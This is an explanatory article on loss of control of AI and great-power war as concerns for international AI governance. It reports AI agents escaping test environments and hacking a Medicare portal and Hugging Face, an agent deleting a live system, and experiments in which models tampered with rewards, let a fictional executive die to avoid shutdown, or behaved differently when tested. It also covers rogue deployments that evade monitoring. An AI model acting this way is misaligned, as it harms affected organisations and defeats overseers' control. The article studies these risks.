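# Loss of control and great-power conflict as risks for international AI governance

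## What are the two risks, and why are they discussed together?

International AI governance is the effort by states to set shared rules for artificial intelligence, which companies in a few countries build and people almost everywhere use. Two risks often cited as reasons for this effort are that people may lose control of AI systems and that competition over AI may draw the great powers, above all the United States and China, into war. Small loss-of-control incidents have begun to occur, while the risk of war over AI is still mostly hypothetical.

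In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent (a program that works through a task in many steps on its own) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The American company OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. ITPro reported that the non-public material it accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual's records. OpenAI said the agent also read some of the portal's internal program files and settings. The company's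 delay in reporting the breach angered ministers. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, but the company wrote to the Australian agency only on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. "Our models took actions we did not intend," the company said in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

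There is no comparable public case of the second danger. The closest is a planning exercise described in *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota. In March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, met in Ottawa for a day to work through imagined futures. In one of these, a single country has an AI far more capable than any human and can control it. Several participants thought nuclear confrontation was the main risk in such a world. One said it might begin when a rival, fearing a permanent disadvantage, strikes "before the power gap becomes too big". This would be a preventive attack, which a state makes to stop another from becoming stronger later.

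The full danger did not occur in either case. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept access to the Australian server, and the nuclear strike is hypothetical.

### The terms

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and regaining control is very hard or impossible. It could happen suddenly, if a system evades or overpowers the people in charge of it. It could also happen through what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which companies, armies and ministries hand more and more decisions to AI systems until people have little say.

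Misalignment differs from loss of control. It means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned system may still be easy to switch off, in which case nobody has lost control of it. Aligning each system does not guarantee control either, because systems that each do what their users want may together produce a result that none of those users wanted. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, treats alignment as one part of a wider "control problem", which is how to make human intention govern what an advanced AI does. For readers who find runaway AI implausible, he compares this problem to the one societies have always had in controlling powerful bodies they created, such as corporations and armies. Their solutions are a patchwork that sometimes fails badly, as in a military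 coup. Dafoe expects the problems of controlling AI and controlling these bodies to become entangled as AI makes some of the bodies stronger.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Cass-Beggs and da Mota admit that "vastly exceeding" human ability is a vague standard, and the Trump administration has made the term less clear by using "super intelligence" for AI in general. A great power is a state whose military and economic power shapes world politics. Here the term means the United States and China, and also Russia when the subject is nuclear weapons. Great-power conflict is armed conflict between such states, including conflict that starts small and escalates.

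Dafoe uses "governance" to mean all the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, as well as the aspiration that these should lead to good decisions. International governance includes treaties, shared technical standards, joint research bodies and hotlines.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, or whether it will. One measure of progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need to do them. METR, an American organisation, estimates this by testing AI models, mostly on software tasks. Its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) gives an estimate of 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure beyond 16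 hours.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Around 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI to do wrong, for instance by faking a video of a politician or turning a drone into a flying bomb. Accidents were cases where a system behaved in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the street. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step in a longer chain of causes. If one looks only at that step, the remedies will address only that step, for example by punishing the culprit or training the engineer better.

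Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third perspective, which they called structural. A technology can cause harm by changing people's incentives, even when every machine works as designed and nobody intends harm. Their historical example is the European railways before 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. One well-known interpretation is that this helped turn a crisis into a general war that few had wanted, though historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. The AI example concerns second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with weapons that survived it. If better data analysis let one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, while it still had weapons to use, even if it wanted only to defend itself. This could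 happen without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it was.

Structural conditions also shape how AI is developed. One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Market competition and pressure within the company thus contributed to the accident.

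The Uber case shows that the three labels can overlap, so they are more useful as three questions to ask about the same event. The structural question is whether the risk would have been much the same if one person had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to asking why a slope became so steep rather than what set off the avalanche. The first two questions are easy to answer for the Medicare breach, which was an accident because nobody told the agent to break in. The third is harder, because it depends on why the company let an agent without its usual safeguards onto the live internet, and whether the speed of its rivals influenced that decision.

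Analysts usually class loss of control as an accident risk and great-power war as a structural risk. It makes sense to discuss them together because the same competition may contribute to both. A company or government that fears falling behind has a motive to skimp on testing, and its rival has reason to fear what the winner will do. Legislatures, regulators and courts can change these incentives for everyone within a country at once, but no authority has that power between countries, so any restraint must come from the states themselves.

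### How the pairing arose

Dafoe's handbook chapter, which draws on work he published in 2020, includes both dangers among four clusters of extreme risks from AI. The first is inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism, in which machines displace workers and surveillance makes dictatorships more durable. The second is great-power war. AI might speed up a crisis beyond what people can manage (a "flash war"), reward whoever strikes first, shift the balance of power or yield new means of destruction. The third covers the problems of control, alignment and political order. The fourth is the erosion of values by competition, in which competitors give up safety, privacy or anything else that slows them down. This competition links the second and third clusters. Dafoe thinks security competition between great powers is among the hardest dynamics to govern, and suspects that the greatest risks may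 eventually require stronger global institutions than any yet built.

Policy institutes began to study the subject seriously in 2025. The American research institute RAND produced *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) with the University of Pennsylvania, as part of its programme on the geopolitics of AGI. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which builders of the first atomic bombs founded in 1945, published *Converging Risks* (2026) after workshops on biology, cyber operations, nuclear risk and military AI that more than 300 people attended. FAS uses a formula from national security planning, in which risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and points out that advanced AI does not fit it neatly. A threat is normally an adversary, and a vulnerability is a weakness in one's own defences. But if human oversight of a powerful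 AI system is weak enough, that vulnerability can itself create the threat by turning the system into an adversary.

FAS also distinguishes three camps by what they expect of AI. The first thinks today's AI is overhyped and likely to disappoint. The second sees a "normal technology", powerful in the way that steam and electricity were. The third expects increasingly autonomous systems that may exceed human abilities, and mostly this camp ranks loss of control among the main risks. The risk of war does not depend on the third camp being right, because even a normal technology can unsettle a nuclear balance.

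The two dangers come from a longer agenda that also includes misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states, the concentration of power in a few hands, and economic disruption. Many practitioners would put one of the others first. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of American national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 72 percent placed misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, more than chose any other answer. Yet most respondents also judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership, according to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported both this survey and the FAS project.

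### The Ottawa scenarios

The March 2025 workshop is the clearest official setting in which the two risks appear together. It was hosted by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The workshop report, published in 2026, reflects its authors' views, not the government's.

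Cass-Beggs and da Mota start from three unknowns about AI in 2030. The first is how capable it will be, on a five-step scale from a stall to superintelligence. The second is whether people will be able to control it, and the third is whether there will be many leading developers, two, or one. These make 30 combinations, of which they develop five.

| Scenario for 2030 | What it assumes | Main danger | Response |
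|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI little better than in 2026, but more reliable | Misuse | Promote adoption; strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced AI just short of AGI, mostly controllable | Gradual disempowerment amid economic upheaval | Manage disruption; coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between their owners | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
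| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation to make it serve humanity |
| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Extinction or disempowerment of humanity | International cooperation to prevent its creation |

The third and fifth rows show the two risks in their purest form, and they call for different kinds of remedy. For rivals who each control a superintelligence, the remedy is arms control. They keep their systems but agree to limit AI's role in key military decisions, and perhaps agree in advance how far sabotage and retaliation may go, so that neither side escalates by surprise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think two such powers might settle into a stable stand-off, since neither could be sure of winning, but they expect the danger to be greatest early on, before the balance has formed, when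 each side may misjudge the other.

Limits on use would not protect against a superintelligence that no one controls, because the danger begins once it exists. For this risk, the report therefore proposes an agreement that no one anywhere will develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has found the global risk tolerable. Scientists would help define capability thresholds, and developers would need permission before starting work on any system above them. The report also outlines a fallback, in which governments isolate or destroy the data centre where a rogue system has emerged and, if necessary, shut down large parts of the internet. This is unlikely to work, according to the report, because a system clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to hide until it is too late.

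Taken literally, the two rows exclude each other, because control of superintelligence works in one and fails in the other. But both risks are present in an earlier scenario, the Precarious Precipice, in which competitors pressure each other to adopt AI faster than is wise, a sudden advance might expose one side's nuclear forces, and unreliable agents run critical systems. By 2030 in that scenario, agents can complete coding and engineering tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. Agents in 2026 can already complete tasks at the lower end of that range, by METR's standard of succeeding half the time.

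The scenarios are not forecasts and carry no numerical probabilities, though the report calls a stall unlikely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately chose extreme futures because governments neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence, which they think highly unlikely under short timelines, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They argue that the set deserves serious attention because even a five percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare. The five percent is an illustration, and someone in the mirage camp would put the chance much lower. The scenarios came from a background paper circulated before the workshop, and the 30 participants contributed a day's discussion.

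That discussion brought out one difference between the risks. Some participants insisted that the risk of war depends on whether others believe a country has superintelligence. If so, a government that wrongly thinks its rival is months away from superintelligence might strike at a programme that would have failed. The discussion also strongly reflected a Canadian perspective. Some participants called a superintelligence in Chinese hands alone "the worst thing that could possibly happen", while several took comfort in the United States being an ally. A similar group in Beijing would presumably have been more worried about a superintelligence in American hands alone.

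## How could people lose control of AI systems, and how strong is the evidence?

The Ottawa workshop assumed an uncontrollable AI and asked how governments should respond. Researchers who study how people could lose control usually describe three routes. A misaligned system might gather resources and resist correction. AI systems might take over AI research and advance it faster than people can check the results. Or people might lose their influence through gradual disempowerment, without any system resisting them.

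### A misaligned system that resists correction

Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and the reward only roughly measures what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of a model rewarded for predicting the next word when its developers want accurate and helpful answers. A model can learn to exploit such gaps, which researchers call reward hacking. It can also learn an aim that matches the developers' wishes in training but departs from them in new conditions, which is known as goal misgeneralisation. "Aim" here means whatever a system's actions steadily tend towards, whether or not the system has feelings or wishes.

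A system cannot finish a task after someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any aim, as do money, computing power and access to other machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this thesis, known as instrumental convergence, in 2012. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a version of it for idealised agents that learn from rewards, showing that under most reward functions the best course is to keep many options open. Their proof applies to agents that act optimally, which today's language models do not.

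*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main versions of the argument that people could lose control of AI. In Ajeya Cotra's 2022 version, a model that can tell it is in training behaves well because good behaviour earns reward and, later, deployment. Once it has enough power, it seizes control of its own rewards. Dung (2025) reduces the case to four premises: it is possible to build AI that could disempower humanity by 2100; someone will build it, because no single developer can stop the others; it will be misaligned, because alignment is very hard; and a misaligned system of this kind would try to take power.

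Dung's conclusion depends on all four premises. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 6 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why two people who both find every premise plausible can disagree widely about how likely the conclusion is.

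The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, in 2025. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) lists three conditions for losing control of a single system at a given moment: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The loss of control lasts only if people also notice too late or have no means of stopping the system once they notice.

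### AI research that outruns its overseers

AI companies already use agents in their own work. As agents take on more of the research, each model helps build its successor, and staff review a shrinking share of what the agents do. A misaligned model could then weaken the tests or pass its aims on to future models without escaping, because it would already have access to the company's computers and to the code of those models.

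Control would fail in this way only if agents could do research with little human help and their work sped up progress enough to outpace safety testing. At least one misaligned model would also have to go unnoticed, and the people in charge would have to keep going even as they understood less and less of the work. The speed-up is uncertain because experiments take computing power and time, however many agents plan them. Other AI systems could help check the work if people had good reason to trust them.

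METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to an inspection of this risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored agents. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

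The inspection depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information, and each could redact what it had shared. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, but these terms probably make the published account somewhat more favorable to the companies than the private one.

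### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI did most of this work more cheaply, institutions could prosper without most of the population, and strikes, purchases and eventually votes would give people less influence. These effects would reinforce each other. For example, a state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens who wanted to restrain those companies.

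For this to happen, AI must replace people in most of the roles that give them influence, and institutions that keep people in charge must lose out to competitors that do not. The laws and customs that protect people must also weaken as people's economic value falls, and people must fail to reverse the process while they still can. Those protections might not weaken. States look after many pensioners who neither work nor fight, which suggests that influence does not rest on economic usefulness alone. But those pensioners vote, and their states still need other people's work.

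The evidence for this route is mostly expert judgement. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, digital investigation and AI safety. They found that human oversight deteriorates as agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and unintentionally hand over authority. They think a legitimately deployed agent that goes beyond its task is a more immediate danger than one that escapes, because it needs no ability that agents lack today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also treats a gradual loss as more likely than a sudden one. Neither work measures whether people as a whole have lost influence, and it is hard to say how to measure this.

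### Three grades of loss of control

The term "loss of control" can cover both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and a machine that ends civilisation. To separate such cases, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) extracts 12 concrete scenarios from 130 works. It sorts them into three grades by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun).

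A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the threshold of economic damage that American agencies use for national-level events. For example, in December 2025, a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a routine bug to fix. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the agent instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

*Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. There are no known cases. A hypothetical example is a group of AI agents that spreads through data centres in several countries and disrupts electricity supplies for weeks, until operators remove the agents by shutting down large parts of the network.

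*Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, meaning human extinction. The worst version of the Ottawa workshop's rogue superintelligence is an example. Gradual disempowerment fits this grade badly, because people could survive for centuries without ever regaining control of their institutions.

Apollo Research also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced system has enough ability, resources and access that a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict event. Society could enter this state without any accident, as companies and governments give capable systems more permissions. A system could also widen its own access. A period without accidents would then be poor evidence of safety, because the conditions for a disaster might already exist.

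### What tests have found

Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the experimental evidence. From the literature on power-seeking AI, they took eight properties that could help a system escape control and examined 19 studies of them. Three team members separately rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative, and one with mostly "caution" ratings as weak evidence for or against.

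| Property | Meaning | Studies | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without help | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended aim learned in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in what training rewards | 2 | Weakly plausible |
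| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing its own circumstances and using that knowledge | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to reach some end | 7 | Weakly plausible |

The study counts add up to more than 19 because some studies covered several properties. "Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Uuk and colleagues do not combine the eight judgements into one estimate for loss of control because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together.

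The individual experiments show why the ratings are low. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training did not remove the behaviour. But it occurred in fewer than one percent of trials, after training that real developers might never use. Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in invented crises where they faced being shut down. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, describes a scenario of this kind in which many models cancelled a safety alert and left a fictional executive to die in a room losing oxygen. In such scenarios, a harmful act is the model's only way to keep its goal, so the result may reflect role-play or problem-solving under odd constraints.

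Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that models could copy themselves, but Black and colleagues (2025) tested the component tasks separately and found that models fell short of self-replication. Neither study showed a system surviving on its own against realistic obstacles.

No study earned the top rating for how well its results carry over to real use. This may be partly unavoidable, because no responsible researcher would let a system escape to find out whether it could. To a lesser degree, results from ordinary tests also fail to carry over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks. The report adds that developers cannot give the kind of numerical assurance that regulators often require in mature safety-critical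 industries.

All three of the assessment's raters have ties to a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, and they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Both factors would push the verdict towards alarm, so a modest verdict from these raters is more convincing than one from sceptics. A larger problem is that the assessment covers only models released up to mid-2025. Its least alarming judgement, on situational awareness, already looks doubtful. According to the February 2026 announcement of the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a model may pass a safety test without being safe. "There were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year," Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

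### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on hacking exercises with their safety refusals reduced. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. The agents gained administrator access to several groups of internal machines and the ability to change part of the company's source code. They also used four accounts at four other online services. Hugging Face found little damage. The only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking exercises, and the company saw no sign that they had altered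 public models or software.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early accounts said they wanted to steal the answers to the exercises.

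It is still unclear why training produced this behaviour. METR argues that for a full inquiry, investigators would need to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The Medicare breach had happened in June, with a different target and no hacking exercise to prompt it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one of these models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

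The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw similar behaviour in a fully simulated environment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's filters for cyber requests switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure for the older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

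### From contained incidents to irrecoverable ones

All of these events were deviations in Apollo Research's sense. People stopped the agents and, as far as anyone knows, repaired the damage. The Scientific Panel nevertheless finds that the Hugging Face incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment in a real system. The panel's simpler interpretation is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and that better security measures would have prevented the breach. Its more serious interpretation is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. In that case, better security measures would help only until agents learned to plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

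The agents pursued a narrow goal that was part of the test, and there is no public evidence that they tried to keep running after it ended or to gain power for later use. This makes the July attack very different from the takeover that Cotra and Dung describe. But the agents cooperated on a large scale without permission, which many people would have thought unlikely a year earlier.

Past recoveries from AI incidents are weak evidence that people will recover from future ones. Bollinger and colleagues note that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of real incidents of deceptive or disobedient behaviour, mostly minor, by collecting conversations that users post online. If there had been 300 such incidents and people had recovered from every one, a standard statistical rule would put the chance of an irrecoverable outcome at no more than about 1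 percent per incident, with 95 percent confidence. Even a 1 percent chance would be worrying if incidents became common, and the rule assumes that future incidents resemble past ones. They might not, because people were able to recover when they could see what the system had done, and a more capable system might keep them from seeing it.

The count excludes undetected incidents. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind AI capabilities. The incidents of 2026 are therefore good evidence that agents sometimes pursue unintended aims outside the laboratory and that developers' safeguards can fail. They are weak evidence, in either direction, about whether people could recover from a failure by a much stronger system.

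### The sceptics' case

The most developed objection comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come fast. People adopt new systems cautiously where mistakes have serious consequences, which leaves time to find and correct faults.

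Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system that reasons very well can do little unless people give it money, access and authority, which they usually do only after it has proved reliable on less important tasks. The thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips assumes that people would give a system that misreads a simple order the means to carry it out worldwide. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

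Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI can be safe without perfect alignment. Engineers have long controlled unreliable components with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and tight limits on access, and they can use AI to strengthen these defences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. They do not rule out catastrophe, but they think its probability is too uncertain to guide policy, and they prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever happens.

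Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, objects on different grounds. He argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan well. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He says that humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers can build machines whose objectives include limits on their behavior.

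The summer's events bear on both objections. Slow adoption protects the public from systems in wide use, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test inside the developer, so the attack did not depend on customers adopting them. The agents also had not earned their access by proving reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that strict limits on access, which they recommend, would have stopped the attack. The Scientific Panel's simpler reading supports them. Their case would weaken if agents learned to recognise and evade monitoring, and METR's forecast of more robust rogue deployments suggests this could happen.

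LeCun's point about dominance does not address the main argument, instrumental convergence, which requires only that a system pursue some aim competently. His doubts about language models are a stronger objection. If he is right, the irrecoverable scenarios depend on inventions that nobody has made, and there may be many years to prepare. Bounded loss of control would still be possible, because a system can do great damage in computer networks without understanding the physical world.

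The two sides come closest to agreeing on gradual disempowerment. FAS lists automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the main risks on the "normal technology" view. A world in which most people supervise AI is safe only if they supervise it well, and Bollinger and colleagues found reasons to doubt they will.

### Why the harm crosses borders

The systems run in a few places and reach people nearly everywhere. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 64.5 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2 percent from China. A small number of these models support health care, finance and education services in many countries, so a fault in one model can affect all the services that rely on it at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the term "spillover"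 for harm to people who took no part in the activity that caused it. The Medicare breach was a small example, since Australia had no say in how OpenAI ran its test.

The state that hosts an AI system is better placed than others to contain it. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the most capable models need so much computing power that they run through a small number of cloud providers. A government with authority over those providers could order them to cut off an agent if someone had detected it. Other governments can protect their own networks, but they can't switch off a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou.

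This advantage would shrink if a system copied itself to machines abroad, or if it were an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because no single government could then reach every copy. The host state may also learn of an escape only after the damage abroad is done, and it depends on the company to report it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and the agents that left OpenAI's had internet access for days. The direct line that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is meant to let the two governments warn each other of such incidents.

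A host country cannot stop gradual disempowerment by switching off an AI system. A government that slowed its own institutions' use of AI would still trade and compete with countries that did not, and its citizens would still depend on foreign systems. The Scientific Panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, in which each state's safety depends on how well others control the systems they host.

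## Could a state attack a rival to stop it from building advanced AI first?

A government may also fear a foreign AI system that works as its owners intend, because the system could make a rival much stronger. That fear could lead to the kind of preventive attack that worried participants in the Ottawa workshop.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a bargain both would prefer to fighting. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives an example. If Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville, Weakville can hand over 80 percent of the expected spoils, and both avoid the damage of a war.

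In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments go to war. He gave two main reasons. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Fearon gave less weight to a third reason, that some disputed things cannot be divided, because governments can usually trade one issue against another or even draw lots.

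A small example shows how the commitment problem leads to war. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A would win a war today with probability 0.8, and the fighting would do A 0.1 worth of damage. Winning today gives A the prize in both years, so war is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A.

Suppose state B's AI programme will cut state A's chance of winning a war to 0.1 next year. This year, B can offer A at most the whole prize, worth 1. Next year, B need only match what A could get by fighting, which is 0 (a 0.1 chance of winning the prize, minus 0.1 in losses from the war). Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to A, so A attacks if it expects more than that from fighting now.

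If fighting also reduces B's payoff by 0.1, B expects only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from the war. Both states would do better under a deal that gave A 1.6 and B 0.4 over the two years. But B would have to hand over 0.6 next year, when A could no longer force it to, and A knows this. Better intelligence would not help, because both sides already know all the numbers.

Peace would hold if the shift in power were smaller. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, A could still demand 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 next year, so peace would be worth up to 1.6 to A. The break-even point between war and peace is a fall to 0.6.

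A may also be unsure whether the shift will happen. Suppose its chance of winning falls to 0.1 with probability *q* and otherwise stays at 0.8. Next year is worth 0 to A if the chance falls and 0.7 if it doesn't, so peace is worth up to 1 + 0.7 × (1 − *q*). This drops below 1.5 once *q* exceeds about 29 percent. A can therefore have reason to attack even if it thinks the shift probably won't happen.

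These numbers are invented, and a cost of 0.1 is far too low for a war between nuclear powers. The example is useful mainly because it separates the things a government would have to believe before it attacked.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two difficulties. First, a penalty that deters a government today may look trivial once AI has made that government far richer and stronger. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it had the power to dominate, then break its word. Second, even a sincere promise is weak evidence of what a government will want in ten years, because new leaders take office and power may tempt the old ones.

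Public promises are usually somewhat more credible because breaking them is embarrassing. Patell and Guest doubt that embarrassment would be enough here, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country. The fact that private companies build the AI might not reassure a rival either. For example, Chinese military researchers regarded AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

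The problem is easier if the rival is uncertain. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that AI can give a state a "decisive strategic advantage" (the ability to get its way in everything, indefinitely), that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If a leader gives each of these three claims a two-thirds chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all three is about 30 percent, just above the threshold in the example. At one half each, it is 12.5 percent, well below the threshold. A modest reassurance on one point could therefore be enough to prevent an attack, and it would only have to last until the rival had caught up or found some other source of strength.

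### RAND's framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out four variables that would make an attack more or less tempting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). The table lists the beliefs that raise or lower each variable.

| What leaders would consider | Raises the pressure to attack | Lowers the pressure |
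|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AGI brings explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and for a long time | AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, so others can catch up |
| Whether a strike would work | The rival depends on a few vital data centres | The rival has dispersed, hardened and duplicated them |
| What a strike would cost | The attacker can avoid a general war | The attack would probably lead to a general war |
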